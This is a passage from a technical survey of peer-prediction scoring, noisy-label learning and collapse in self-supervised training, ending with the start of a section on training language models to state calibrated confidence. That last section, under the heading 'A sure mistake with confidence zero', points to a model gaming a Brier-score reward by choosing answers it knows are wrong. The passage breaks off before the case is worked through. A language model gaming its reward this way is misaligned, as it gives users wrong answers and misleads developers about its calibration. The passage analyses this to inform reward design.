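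All three alternatives to the plain logarithmic score require computing the dot product for every observation source B might have shown. This is easy for a survey with two possible results but impossible for a photograph. The plain logarithmic score needs the dot product only for the observation that occurred, but then something else has to enforce the constraint.

### Building the constraint into the model

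To check the constraint directly, the investor must sum $v_B$ over every possible observation, once for each label. A black-and-white image of 100 by 100 pixels has $2^{10{,}000}$ possible values. (Kong and Schoenebeck give $2^{100}$, which would already be far too many.) Dividing $v_B$ by its totals requires the same sums, so the problem of the unknown normalising constant returns.

A parametric model can avoid these sums. In *Learning From Crowds*, Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010) study radiologists who label suspicious regions on medical images as malignant or benign. Only a biopsy can establish the correct label, and even that sometimes fails. Source A is a list of measurements from the image. A logistic regression turns these measurements into a probability $p_i$ that region $i$ is malignant. Source B is the radiologists' labels.

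Two numbers describe radiologist $j$. Her sensitivity $\alpha_j$ is the probability that she says "malignant" when the region is malignant, and her specificity $\beta_j$ is the probability that she says "benign" when it is benign. Writing $y_j = 1$ for "malignant" and 0 for "benign", the probability of all the labels for region $i$ is

$$a_i p_i + b_i(1-p_i), \qquad a_i = \prod_j \alpha_j^{y_j}(1-\alpha_j)^{1-y_j}, \qquad b_i = \prod_j \beta_j^{1-y_j}(1-\beta_j)^{y_j}.$$

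This is the dot product of $(p_i, 1-p_i)$ with $(a_i, b_i)$. Summing $a_i$ over every possible pattern of labels gives the product of $\alpha_j + (1-\alpha_j)$ over all the radiologists, which is always 1. The same is true of $b_i$. Twenty radiologists can produce 1,048,576 patterns, but the model describes them with only 40 numbers, and every choice of those numbers satisfies the constraint.

Raykar and colleagues first estimate each region's hidden label as the share of radiologists who labelled it malignant. They use these estimates to calculate each radiologist's sensitivity and specificity and to refit the logistic regression, then use the results to update the label estimates, and repeat. The likelihood never falls between rounds, but the procedure may stop at a local maximum, so they suggest trying several starting points. In their experiments, this method did better than majority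 voting.

The fitted model also shows what happens to uninformative labels. On the log-odds scale, a radiologist's label has a weight of

$$\ln\frac{\alpha_j}{1-\alpha_j} + \ln\frac{\beta_j}{1-\beta_j}.$$

If she is right 80% of the time on both kinds of region, her weight is 2.77. If she says "malignant" 80% of the time whatever she sees, her sensitivity is 0.8, her specificity is 0.2 and her weight is zero. If she is right 20% of the time on both, her weight is −2.77 and each of her labels counts as evidence for the opposite label.

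The same approach works with more than two labels. In Dawid and Skene's 1979 model, each annotator has a confusion matrix, a table of how often she gives each answer for each true label, with the entries for each true label adding up to one. With two labels, the sensitivity and specificity determine the whole table. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) describes special cases of the model, including a "one-coin" model with a single accuracy for each annotator.

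### Comparing outputs instead

Sometimes neither source has a simple model. Kong and Schoenebeck's second objective, the $f$-mutual information gain, needs only the forecasts of two predictors, $h_A$ and $h_B$, and the base rate $p_y$ of each label. It builds on the ratio

$$K(x_A,x_B) = \frac{P(x_A,x_B)}{P(x_A)P(x_B)} = \sum_y \frac{P(y\mid x_A)\,P(y\mid x_B)}{p_y},$$

which measures how much more often two observations occur together than they would by chance. The second equality follows from Bayes' rule if the sources are independent given the label. In the example, the ratio is 1.36 when the sources show the same answer and 0.64 when they differ.

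For any pair of predictors, let $\hat K$ be the same sum with $h_A$ and $h_B$ in place of the true probabilities. In the Kullback-Leibler form of the gain, the payer rewards the logarithm of $\hat K$ on the same case and deducts $\hat K$ itself across different cases:

$$1 + E_{\text{same}}[\ln \hat K] - E_{\text{different}}[\hat K].$$

The true predictors score $1 + 0.066 - 1 = 0.066$. Two predictors that always give "yes" probability 1 have $\hat K = 1/0.5 = 2$ everywhere, so they score $1 + \ln 2 - 2 = -0.307$. If both always predict the base rate, they score zero.

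Kong and Schoenebeck illustrate the comparison with three startups. One predictor gives them success probabilities of 70%, 10% and 50%, and the other gives 60%, 20% and 40%. With a base rate of 50%, the average of $1 + \ln\hat K$ over the three same-company pairs is 1.156, and the average of $\hat K$ over the six pairs of different companies is 0.947. The gain is the difference, 0.21, and calculating it doesn't require knowing the features or survey results.

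The penalty on $\hat K$ for pairs of observations from different cases prevents the predictors from inflating their score. Define $q(x_A,x_B) = P(x_A)P(x_B)\hat K$, an unnormalised report of how likely each pair of observations is. The total of $q$ is the average of $\hat K$ over pairs from different cases. The gain is therefore the logarithmic score of $q$ minus the total of $q$, plus a term that the predictors cannot affect. The gain is highest only when $q$ equals the true joint probabilities, and it then equals the mutual information.

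This argument does not depend on how $\hat K$ was computed. Any positive function of the two observations can earn at most the mutual information. For example, doubling the true $K$ adds $\ln 2$ to the reward but 1 to the charge, so the gain falls from 0.066 to −0.241. (The self-normalised likelihood uses the same inequality.)

The conditional sum-to-one constraint has an equivalent here that is much easier to check. Bayes' rule turns predictor B's forecasts into a model of its source:

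$$v_B(x_B)_y = \frac{h_B(x_B)_y\,P(x_B)}{p_y}.$$

Summing this over all observations gives predictor B's average forecast for label $y$ divided by the label's base rate, so the constraint holds exactly when the average forecasts match the base rates. For a predictor that always forecasts "yes" with certainty, the totals are 2 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The investor can estimate the averages from a few thousand companies instead of summing over every possible observation.

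Other convex functions $f$ with $f(1) = 0$ give other versions of the gain. The payer rewards $f'(\hat K)$ on the same case and deducts $\hat K f'(\hat K) - f(\hat K)$ across different cases. Because a convex curve never falls below its tangents, the gain can't exceed the average of $f(K)$ across different cases. This average is the $f$-mutual information from the payments for answers, except that $f$ now takes the reciprocal of the ratio used there.

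| Choice of $f(t)$ | Reward, same case | Charge, different cases | True predictors | Both certain of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $t\ln t$ (Kullback-Leibler) | $1 + \ln\hat K$ | $\hat K$ | 0.066 | −0.307 |
| $(t-1)^2$ (Pearson) | $2(\hat K - 1)$ | $\hat K^2 - 1$ | 0.130 | −1.000 |
| $\lvert t-1\rvert$ (total variation) | sign of $\ln\hat K$ | sign of $\ln\hat K$ | 0.360 | 0 |

The total variation form depends only on whether $\hat K$ is above or below 1. Predictors that give 51% where the true probability is 80%, and 49% where it is 20%, therefore get the maximum score of 0.360. With the other two forms, predictors reach the maximum only if $\hat K$ equals the true ratio for every pair of observations.

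Schoenebeck and Yu (2020), in *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, use the same bound when reporters give plain answers and the payer does not know how the answers are related. She learns a function like $\hat K$ from the data. If she learns it from questions other than the ones she pays for, an imperfect function can only underestimate the mutual information on average, so reporters cannot gain by misleading her into learning a poor one. The method also covers continuous answers, such as drivers' commuting times.

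### Paying people for their forecasts

Kong and Schoenebeck turn the gain into a payment scheme, the multi-task common ground mechanism. Alice and Bob forecast the labels for at least two similar questions, and each sees the questions in a separate random order. The payer knows the base rates and pays both of them the gain. If both are honest, each earns the mutual information on average. With only yes/no answers, no payment based on a fixed number of questions could average to the ordinary mutual information, but forecasts let the payer calculate $K$ directly.

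Payments vary widely around the average. With two questions in the hidden-label example, honest reporters lose money 77% of the time. They earn a positive amount, 0.67, only when they agree on both questions and the two answers are different. Someone who reports 50% on every question always earns zero. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) raises this problem for payments based on mutual information more generally. When payments can be negative, honesty does not dominate a constant report for every attitude to risk, and a cautious reporter may prefer the certain zero.

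When there is only one question, the payer cannot compare different cases. Kong and Schoenebeck's single-question common ground mechanism pays both reporters $\ln\hat K$. Suppose Bob is honest. Multiplying $\hat K$ by the probability of Bob's observation gives

$$P(x_B)\,\hat K = \sum_y h_A(y)\,P(x_B\mid y),$$

where $h_A$ is now Alice's report. These numbers add up to one over Bob's possible observations, so Alice is in effect forecasting what Bob saw. Her payment is the logarithmic score of that forecast, minus a term she can't influence. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, and it pays 0.066 on average.

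But if both reporters claim to be certain of "yes", each earns $\ln 2 = 0.693$, about ten times as much, and neither gains by deviating alone. Honesty is best for Alice only if Bob's forecasts match the base rate on average, which the payer can't check from one report. The reporters earn most by agreeing on the rarest label. If 10% of startups succeed, two reporters who claim to be certain of success earn 2.30 each, while two who claim to be certain of failure earn 0.11 each. Kong and Schoenebeck accept that no single-question scheme can reward honesty more than every such agreement.

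*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) instead scores each forecast against that of a reference person who has seen more information. The reference forecast stands in for the outcome, so the scheme depends on that person being honest.

Kong and Schoenebeck left experiments with real forecasters to future work. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviewed more than 25 schemes for unverifiable answers and concluded that the evidence was too weak to recommend using them yet, mainly because respondents struggle to understand how they are paid. One of the more promising results came from a trial of a simpler scheme with 1,284 people, in which researchers told some participants that they would earn most by predicting the forecasts of a group of proven experts. These participants were significantly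 more accurate than people who had no incentive. A payer using the common ground mechanisms would have to explain logarithms of products of forecasts, or ask people to trust that they will earn more by being honest.

### When the sources share more than the label

Both objectives assume that the label accounts for everything the two sources have in common. In an example from Kong and Schoenebeck, a company's features and a survey both reflect the sex of its chief executive, which they suppose has nothing to do with success. The assumption then fails because the sources are related even among companies that will all succeed.

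The chief executive's sex then has the same effect as a shared cue among reporters. If half of the chief executives are women, two predictors that forecast success for one sex and failure for the other gain $\ln 2 = 0.693$, compared with 0.066 for the true forecasts of success. An investor who maximised the gain would end up with two predictors of the chief executive's sex. If human forecasters share this prejudice, the payer can't avoid paying them for it.

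Raykar and colleagues doubt the assumption in their own application. Almost every radiologist recognises an advanced cancer, so their labels agree more on easy cases than the model allows. The researchers also note that some radiologists are better at detecting particular kinds of lesion, while the model gives each radiologist a single accuracy for all malignant regions.

Kong and Schoenebeck suggest removing the shared information from one source, or adding it to the label that the predictors forecast. When the forecasters are people, the payer can pair those who have separate sources of information. All these remedies require the payer to know what the sources share.

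### When several models fit equally well

Even if the sources are independent given the label, the highest score may not identify the true forecasts. In the hidden-label example, suppose predictor A gives "yes" a probability of 100% when its source is "yes" and 0% when its source is "no", while predictor B gives 68% and 32%. The ratio $\hat K$ is then $0.68/0.5 = 1.36$ when the sources agree and 0.64 when they differ, the same as for the true predictors. This pair also gets the maximum score of 0.066, even though predictor A is right only 80% of the time.

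The joint model has the same problem, whether or not overconfident predictors are the aim. It can treat source A's observation as the hidden label and give source B an accuracy of 68%, which satisfies the conditional sum-to-one constraint and scores −0.627. McAllester (2018) anticipates this objection in *Information Theoretic Co-Training*, where copying one of the sources also maximises a similar objective. He replies that his goal is to measure the mutual information, and that copying a complicated source would measure it poorly. This defence is reasonable for that purpose, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know the chance that a company will succeed.

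Kong and Schoenebeck deal with the problem by assuming that the solution is unique apart from swapping the labels' names. They expect this to hold when the sources have many possible values and there are few labels, because there are then many more equations than unknowns. But counting equations is not enough. With two labels, let $a$ and $b$ be the two forecasts of "yes" and $r$ its base rate. Then

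$$\hat K - 1 = \frac{(a-r)(b-r)}{r(1-r)}.$$

If we multiply the distance of each of predictor A's forecasts from the base rate by 1.1, and divide the distance of each of predictor B's by 1.1, every $\hat K$ stays the same. This works for any number of source values, as long as every forecast stays between 0 and 100%. In the example, predictor A's forecast after seeing "yes" can be anything from 68% to 100%.

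With two labels, the solution is unique only if each source has some results that occur only when the label is "yes" and others that occur only when it is "no". For startups, some survey results would have to occur only for successful companies, and others only for failures. Similar conditions arise in non-negative matrix factorisation, which splits a table into a product of smaller non-negative tables. *Learning From Hidden Traits* (2016) explains that the split can be unique if the smaller tables have enough zeros in suitable places. *Co-clustering of Response and Covariate Variables* (2026) describes one standard condition of this kind as strong and says that it may fail in practice.

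A third source is often a better solution. Suppose a third reporter is also independent of the others given the label and agrees with each of them 68% of the time. If reporter A's observation were itself the label, the other two would agree only $0.68^2 + 0.32^2 = 56\%$ of the time. They actually agree 68% of the time, so the investor can rule that explanation out. If each reporter makes both kinds of mistake equally often, the three agreement rates imply that either each reporter is right 80% of the time or each is right 20% of the time.

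*Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (Allman, Matias and Rhodes, 2009) uses a theorem by Joseph Kruskal to establish such results for models with at least three sources and a known number of labels. With enough variety in the sources, the data determine everything about the model except the order of the labels, outside a set of exceptional cases with probability zero. *Nonparametric Estimation of Multi-View Latent Variable Models* (2013) shows that, for three sources of the same kind, it is sufficient that no label's distribution of observations is a weighted combination of the others'.

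This gives the radiologists' model a second advantage, because it treats each radiologist as a separate source, so an image and two radiologists provide three sources. A model that treated all the radiologists' labels as one observation could satisfy the conditional sum-to-one constraint and still leave the forecasts undetermined. When only two sources are available, such as an image and a single noisy label, Kong and Schoenebeck suggest restricting the candidates to a family, such as linear regressions, that contains only the desired solution. A few cases with known labels can also show whether the names have been swapped, and whether predictions made with 100% certainty are right only 80% of the time.

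## Preventing constant outputs when networks are trained on agreement

A neural network can learn from unlabelled photographs by giving matching outputs for two views of the same photograph, such as two different crops. The designer hopes it will learn what the views have in common. But the outputs also match perfectly if the network gives the same output for every photograph, which is known as collapse. Two predictors that always forecast success agree in the same way. Several of the remedies for collapse come directly from the payment schemes for human reporters.

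### Labels from a careless annotator

One of the two views can be a label that a person gave the image. Xu, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *L_DMI*, describe an annotator who labels medical images, of which 10% show a malignant growth and 90% a benign one. She labels every benign image correctly but also labels nine in ten malignant images "benign", so only 1% of all the images carry the label "malignant". A classifier that is always right agrees with 91% of her labels, while one that always outputs "benign" agrees with 99%.

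| Classifier | Agreement with her labels | Same minus different images | Size of determinant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0.91 | 0.018 | 0.009 |
| Always "benign" | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| Always wrong | 0.09 | −0.018 | 0.009 |

Most classifiers are trained on the logarithmic score, which is called cross-entropy when its sign is reversed. Because the score is proper, the best forecast is the true probability that the annotator labels the image "malignant", which is 10% for a malignant image and 0% for a benign one. These forecasts differ between malignant and benign images, but the user loses that information by taking only the likelier label, which is always "benign".

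Liu and Guo (2019), in *Peer Loss Functions*, train a classifier on such labels without knowing the annotator's error rates. Peer loss is based on Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment. It scores the classifier's output against the label of the same image, then subtracts the score for an output and a label from different images, so a constant classifier gets zero. The third column of the table shows the result when the score is simple agreement.

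Liu and Guo prove that, under mild conditions, their method finds the classifier that clean labels would have given, or one nearly as good. The example suggests why it may be slightly worse. Under the agreement version, the best classifier labels an image "malignant" whenever the chance of malignancy is above the base rate of 10%. It would therefore label an image with a 15% chance "malignant", although "benign" is more likely to be correct. This does not reduce accuracy if the two classes are equally common or if every image can be classified with certainty.

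### The determinant as a training objective

Xu and colleagues, who include Yuqing Kong, turn her determinant payment into a training objective. For each batch of images, they build a table $U$ of how much probability the classifier gives to each class when the annotator gives each label:

$$U_{c\tilde c} = \frac1N \sum_i h(x_i)_c \,\mathbf 1[\tilde y_i = \tilde c].$$

Here $h(x_i)_c$ is the classifier's probability for class $c$, and the last factor is 1 if the label of image $i$ is $\tilde c$ and 0 otherwise. The score is $\ln|\det U|$. A constant classifier makes the determinant zero, so its score is minus infinity.

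Kong's payment needs two batches to avoid bias, but Xu and colleagues train on one batch of 128 or 256 images at a time and accept a small bias. Taking the logarithm of the determinant keeps the numbers manageable, since the determinant is at most $10^{-10}$ for ten equally common classes.

If the annotator's mistakes depend only on the true class, they multiply every classifier's determinant by the same factor. The careless annotator's factor is 0.1, which reduces the perfect classifier's determinant from 0.09 on clean labels to 0.009. Taking the logarithm turns this factor into a constant shift, so this label noise cannot change which classifier scores best.

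Mutual information does not always preserve the order of classifiers when the labels are noisy. Xu and colleagues give an example of two classifiers whose mutual information with the true labels is 0.0242 and 0.0224. With noisy labels, the values are 0.00321 and 0.00323, so the order reverses. The determinants fall from 0.05 and 0.04 to 0.020 and 0.016, so their order stays the same.

Their theorem shows that a classifier that is always right gets the highest score, and that only classifiers that match it except for the names of the classes can tie with it. The theorem assumes that the labels retain some information about every distinction between classes. Renaming the classes doesn't change the determinant-based score, so the names have to be settled some other way. In the experiments, each network was first trained on the logarithmic score, which probably settled them.

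To test the careless-annotator case, Xu and colleagues took Fashion-MNIST, 70,000 small pictures of fashion products, and merged its classes into bags (10%) and clothes (90%). They then relabelled a growing share of one class as the other. The logarithmic score did about as well as the determinant objective until most of a class had the wrong label. Beyond that point, the determinant objective still performed well, but the logarithmic score produced a constant classifier, which was right 90% of the time if it always output "clothes" and 10% if it always output "bags".

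The gain was smaller on Clothing1M, a dataset of a million shop photographs labelled from the sellers' text. Accuracy on clean test images was 72.5% with the determinant, 68.9% with the logarithmic score and 71.6% with the best of three other methods for noisy labels. Xu and colleagues also report that their objective sometimes has no advantage when the labels are clean.

Using the determinant sacrifices calibration. *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels* (2021) shows that, with two classes, the best output under the determinant is always 0 or 1. In the example of cloudy and clear mornings, a network that outputs the true chances of rain, 50% and 10%, has a determinant of 0.04, while one that outputs 100% and 0% has a determinant of 0.10. The determinant therefore rewards exaggeration, as the linear rule does, except that the threshold between outputs of 0 and 1 is the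 base rate instead of 50%. The output indicates which class the network predicts, but it is not a reliable probability.

Researchers still use the method. *From Noisy Historical Maps to Time-Series Oil Palm Mapping Without Annotation* (2026) applies it to 10-metre-resolution satellite images of Malaysia and Indonesia, using 100-metre-resolution plantation labels. Errors in such coarse labels are probably most common along the edges of plantations. If so, the errors depend on the image as well as the true class, which the theorem does not allow.

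### Annotators who copy one another

When several people label each image, the simplest approach is to train on the majority label. This fails if most labellers make no effort. In *Max-MIG*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2019) simulated ten experts who could tell dogs from cats 55% of the time and fifteen who labelled every image "cat", so the majority label was always "cat".

Max-MIG treats the image as one source and the whole set of labels as the other, and maximises Kong and Schoenebeck's mutual information gain. It trains two predictors together:

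- A neural network forecasts the class from the image.
- An aggregator forecasts the class from the labels. It has a list of weights for every label each expert might give, adds up the lists for the labels she and the others actually gave, and applies softmax to the total.

The gain penalises agreement across different images, so constant forecasts cannot score above zero. An expert who always says "cat" adds the same numbers to the total for every image, so her labels cannot help the aggregator tell images apart. In the simulation, the image classifier was right 71.1% of the time with the fifteen idle experts and 71.4% without them.

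The aggregator is deliberately simple to prevent memorisation. Kong and Schoenebeck's theory allows any pair of predictors, but it assumes unlimited data. Ten experts and ten classes give ten billion possible patterns of labels, so almost every image in a finite dataset could have its own pattern. An unrestricted aggregator could memorise an arbitrary class for each image, and a large enough network could memorise the same classes.

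Cao and colleagues prove that this simple aggregator is sufficient if some group of experts make independent mistakes and their labels contain all the information about the class that the full set of labels does. Nobody needs to know who these experts are, and the others may copy them. A likelihood model like the one for the radiologists assumes that everyone's mistakes are independent, so it treats a copied label as new evidence. The table compares Max-MIG with AggNet, a neural-network version of that model, on CIFAR-10. Each independent expert labelled 20% of the images correctly.

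| Experts | AggNet | Max-MIG |
|---|---|---|
| Ten independent experts | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| The same ten and fifteen who always say "airplane" | 62.5% | 70.0% |
| The same ten and two who copy one of them | 38.3% | 67.6% |

Max-MIG's lead was smaller with real annotators. In LabelMe, where Mechanical Turk workers labelled photographs, the 1,000 training images had about 2.5 labels each, and the workers were right 69% of the time. Max-MIG reached 86.4% accuracy, against 85.2% for AggNet and 80.4% for the majority label. The case for Max-MIG over a likelihood model therefore depends mainly on the simulations and on how often real annotators copy one another.

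### When an energy can be constant

Many networks train without labels. An encoder turns an image into a list of numbers, its features, and other programs later use these features to classify or search for images. Training rewards the encoder for giving similar features to two views of the same image.

In a 2006 tutorial on energy-based learning, Yann LeCun and colleagues analysed when training on agreement fails. An energy is a number that should be low when $x$ and $y$ belong together. The simplest objective only lowers the energy of pairs in the data, which works for some architectures but not others. Suppose the energy is $(ax - y)^2$ and training can adjust $a$. Setting $a$ to zero removes the dependence on $x$, but the energy is then $y^2$, which is above zero unless $y$ is zero. If the energy is instead $(ax - by)^2$ and training can adjust both $a$ and $b$, setting both to zero gives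 every pair an energy of zero.

The first architecture avoids constant outputs because one side of the comparison is fixed. The second needs an objective that also raises the energy of wrong pairs. A constant energy would satisfy a requirement that a correct pair's energy be no higher than a wrong pair's, so the tutorial favoured objectives that require a gap between the two. Maximum likelihood also creates a gap, because the normalising constant penalises low energy everywhere.

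### Contrasting each image with others

The most widely used objective of this kind asks the encoder to pick out the matching view from a set of candidates. Let $f(x)$ and $f(y)$ be the features of two views of one image, each scaled to length one, and let $x_1, \dots, x_M$ be views of other images, called negatives. The contrastive score, also known as InfoNCE, is

$$\ln \frac{e^{f(x)\cdot f(y)/\tau}}{e^{f(x)\cdot f(y)/\tau} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} e^{f(x_i)\cdot f(y)/\tau}},$$

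where the temperature $\tau$ is a positive number that the designer chooses. The fraction is a softmax over $M+1$ candidates, so this is the logarithmic score of a normalised forecast of which candidate is the partner. (Noise-contrastive estimation asks a similar question about data and noise.) A constant encoder gives each candidate the same probability and scores $-\ln(M+1)$, which is −5.55 with 256 negatives.

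Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, work out what the score rewards as the number of negatives grows. After adding $\ln M$, it approaches

$$\frac1\tau E\bigl[f(x)\cdot f(y)\bigr] - E_x\Bigl[\ln E_{x'}\, e^{f(x')\cdot f(x)/\tau}\Bigr].$$

The first term is highest when the two views of each image have identical features, which Wang and Isola call alignment. The second is highest when the features of different images spread evenly over the sphere of possible directions, which they call uniformity. The table shows this limit for features on a circle, with a temperature of 0.5.

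| Encoder | Score |
|---|---|
| Spread evenly, but the two views of an image are unrelated | −0.82 |
| Same output for every image | 0 |
| Half the images at one point, half at the opposite point | 0.67 |
| Spread evenly, and the two views match | 1.18 |

This proves that a collapsed encoder, which gives a constant output, cannot have the highest score if a better encoder exists, but not that training will find the better one. Perfect scores on both terms may also be impossible, because a finite set of images with matching views cannot fill the sphere.

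The limit on length instead stops an encoder from raising its score by scaling up its features. If an encoder already ranks the right partner first, multiplying all its features by ten would push that partner's softmax probability closer to 1 without adding any information.

Minimising the average dot product between the features of different images doesn't guarantee uniformity, because the average is as low when the features are split equally between two opposite points as when they are spread evenly. An encoder could therefore minimise it by only sorting images into two groups. Wang and Isola instead measure uniformity with the average of $e^{-t\lVert f(x)-f(x')\rVert^2}$ over pairs of images, where $t$ is a positive constant, and prove that only the even spread minimises it. Training directly on alignment and this measure produced features about as good as those from contrastive training,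 or better.

In practice, more negatives usually help, and some systems use tens of thousands. Earlier theory suggested the reverse, because its error bounds grew with the number of negatives. In *Statistical Consistency and Generalization of Contrastive Representation Learning*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove that with $n$ images and $m$ negatives shared by all of them, the error is at most of order $1/\sqrt m + 1/\sqrt n$, which shrinks as $m$ grows. Extra negatives therefore help little once $m$ is well above $n$.

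Li and colleagues also prove that as the contrastive score approaches its maximum, the chance that a relevant item ranks above an irrelevant one does too. They count ties as half, so a constant encoder gets 50%. Their guarantee covers finding the right partner, but not whether that partner is useful to find.

### Requiring features to vary

Comparing every image with many others takes memory and computation, so some methods check the batch as a whole instead. VICReg (variance-invariance-covariance regularisation) penalises a feature if its standard deviation across the batch falls below a set level. A constant encoder receives the full penalty, while one with matching views and varied features receives none. VICReg also penalises covariance between features, because otherwise a hundred features could all be copies of one.

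Fixing two statistics does not determine the shape of the distribution. LeJEPA, which Randall Balestriero and LeCun proposed in 2025, pushes the features towards a normal distribution with the same variance in every direction. It checks this along randomly chosen directions, which takes much less computation than examining the whole distribution. A constant output fails the check in every direction, so the method does not need negatives. Wang and Isola's uniform distribution over the sphere is an earlier target of this kind.

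Another family of methods assigns each image to a cluster and rewards the encoder when both views of the image go to the same one. *Representation Learning via Consistent Assignment of Views over Random Partitions* (Silva and Ramírez Rivera, 2023) studies a version in which the reward is the logarithm of the dot product of the two views' cluster probabilities. An encoder that puts every image in the same cluster can get the maximum reward of zero, like the joint model that predicted everything at once.

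Some methods prevent constant outputs by constraining how images are assigned to clusters. The Sinkhorn-Knopp algorithm alternately rescales the rows and columns of a table of assignment probabilities so that each image's probabilities add up to one and each cluster receives an equal share of the batch. Putting every image in one cluster would violate the second requirement. That requirement is another form of the conditional sum-to-one constraint, with equal base rates.

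Silva and Ramírez Rivera use a penalty instead. They add $\lambda H(\bar p)$ to the score, where $\bar p$ is the average of the cluster probabilities over the batch, $H$ is entropy and $\lambda$ is a weight. In theory, any positive weight makes collapse suboptimal, because fully confident assignments spread equally over $K$ clusters score $\lambda \ln K$, while a constant assignment scores zero.

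They report that the weight is hard to set in practice. If it is too small, consistency dominates and all the images end up in one cluster. If it is too large, the images spread out in a way that has little to do with their content, and the features are poor.

The batch size explains part of the difficulty. With 256 images and 65,536 clusters, confident assignments can use at most 256 clusters, which limits the entropy to 5.5 out of a possible 11.1. The encoder can raise it further only by spreading each image over several clusters. This improves the score once the weight on entropy exceeds 2, because the score counts consistency twice, once in each direction.

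CARP, the proposed solution, randomly divides the clusters into blocks at every training step and applies both parts of the score within each block. When ImageNet photographs were classified by their nearest neighbours in the learned features, accuracy was 51.3% with blocks of 512 clusters but 0.11% with a single block of all 65,536, about what guessing among a thousand classes would give. Block sizes from 32 to 16,384 all gave between 49% and 52%, and the method no longer needs a tuned weight. These experiments vary the block size rather than the weight, so they support the account of the weight only indirectly.

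### Training only one side at a time

BYOL and SimSiam use neither negatives nor a penalty on constant features. At each training step, they treat the features of one view as a fixed target and adjust the network only through the other view. This is called a stop-gradient. A small extra network, the predictor, is trained to predict the target from the other view's features.

A constant output still gets a perfect score, so we can't rule it out by analysing which outputs score best. To avoid it, these methods rely on the path that training takes. We can see how in a toy model where each image is a single number with variance 1 and each view adds independent noise with variance 0.25. The encoder multiplies a view by $a$, the predictor multiplies the result by $b$, and the score is minus the squared distance between the prediction and the target.

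| Method of training | Starting values | Final $a$ |
|---|---|---|
| Adjust through both views, with predictor | $a = 1$, $b = 1$ | 0 |
| Fixed target, no predictor | $a = 1$ | 0 |
| Fixed target, with predictor | $a = 1$, $b = 1$ | 0.8 |
| Fixed target, with predictor | $a = 0.5$, $b = 1$ | 0 |

If training adjusts $a$ through both views, shrinking $a$ always narrows the gap between noisy features, so $a$ falls to zero. With a fixed target, the predictor can allow for the noise, and $a$ stops changing when $b$ reaches 0.8. If the training steps are very small, $a^2 - b^2$ stays constant, so both settle at 0.8 when they start at 1. If $a$ starts at 0.5 and $b$ at 1, the encoder reaches zero before $b$ has fallen to 0.8.

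Real encoders are far more complicated than the toy model, but the model shows why success with a stop-gradient in one setting is weak evidence that it will work in another. CARP also uses a stop-gradient, but its single-block version collapsed both with and without a slowly changing copy of the encoder to supply the targets. A designer who wants assurance against collapse should add a term or constraint that a constant output cannot satisfy, and check the variance of the features during training.

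### A shortcut that still depends on the input

A network can also satisfy a matching objective by ignoring only part of its input. *GCCM* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that predict labels for graphs, which are sets of points joined by links. The network receives the graph and a copy of the correct label with noise added. Training rewards it for predicting the correct label and for giving the same prediction at two different noise levels.

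Both predictions concern the same graph, so the network can make them identical by giving the noisy label zero weight. It then becomes an ordinary predictor that maps each graph to one answer. That answer still depends on the graph because the network is rewarded for correct labels, so the output is not constant. But the network now ignores the noisy labels, which the designers wanted it to learn from.

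Ma and colleagues first replaced the matching term with a contrastive one. This helped little, because the network could tell different graphs apart by their features without using the noisy labels. They also added slightly different noise to the graph's features each time, so that ignoring the label no longer guaranteed a match. The table gives means over five runs.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CLUSTER | ZINC (error) |
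|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary predictor | 98.08% | 72.36% | 77.78% | 0.072 |
| Matching across noise levels | 98.11% | 71.83% | 78.17% | 0.069 |
| With negatives | 98.12% | 71.98% | 78.23% | 0.068 |
| With negatives and noise on features | 98.24% | 72.50% | 78.82% | 0.071 |

The first two columns show results for image sets converted to graphs, CLUSTER contains synthetic graphs, and ZINC contains molecules. The full method improves results clearly on CLUSTER and slightly on the two image sets. On ZINC, adding noise to the features raised the error from 0.068 to 0.071, although Ma and colleagues write that it improved results on every dataset.

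Measurements of the network's first layer support the diagnosis, since the noisy label contributed very little until noise was added to the features. The small gains suggest that the shortcut did limited harm. When the network makes a real prediction, the noisy label it receives is pure noise, with no information about the answer.

### Sharing the wrong information

Suppose a set of photographs is half cats and half dogs, and half of each were taken indoors. An encoder that maps cats to one point and dogs to the opposite point scores 0.67 in the table for contrastive training. An encoder that separates indoor from outdoor photographs also scores 0.67, if both crops show enough of the background. Neither encoder is constant, and the objective does not favour the one the user wants.

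The same problem arises with noisy labels. Xu and colleagues point out that a variable other than the true class may also account for everything the images and labels have in common, in which case no method can distinguish the two from the data alone. The determinant favours the true class if it is more informative about the image than the other variable, but that is a further assumption. This difficulty also arises for networks that learn to give consistent answers about a statement and its negation.

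Capturing more shared information doesn't always help either. Many researchers justify contrastive training as a way to increase a lower bound on the mutual information between two views, but Wang and Isola cite evidence that a tighter bound often leads to worse results on later tasks. Features that work well for one task can also work poorly for another. CARP did well at classifying and retrieving images, but scored 44.2 at locating objects in them, compared with 57.4 for MoCo-v2, an earlier contrastive method.

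Designers control what the encoder learns mainly through their choice of views. If training randomly changes the colours of each crop, the encoder cannot match two crops by their colours and has to rely on something else, such as shape. This helps someone who wants to recognise dogs in any light, but it discards information that someone identifying flowers would need.

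## Training language models to state calibrated confidence

Many questions for language models have an answer key, which networks trained only on agreement lack. A developer can use these questions to train a model to state how likely its answer is to be right. The model gives an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1, a program checks the answer against the key, and reinforcement learning makes responses with higher rewards more likely.

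The reward depends on a single yes/no event, whether the answer is right, so the developer doesn't need to make probabilities sum to one. But unlike a weather forecaster, who can't choose the weather, a model chooses the event that its confidence is about when it chooses its answer.

### A sure mistake with confidence zero

Let $c$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $q$ be the stated confidence. The Brier score gives the reward $-(q-c)^2$. If the model's probability that the answer is right is $p$, the expected reward is highest when $q = p$, where it equals $-p(1-p)$.

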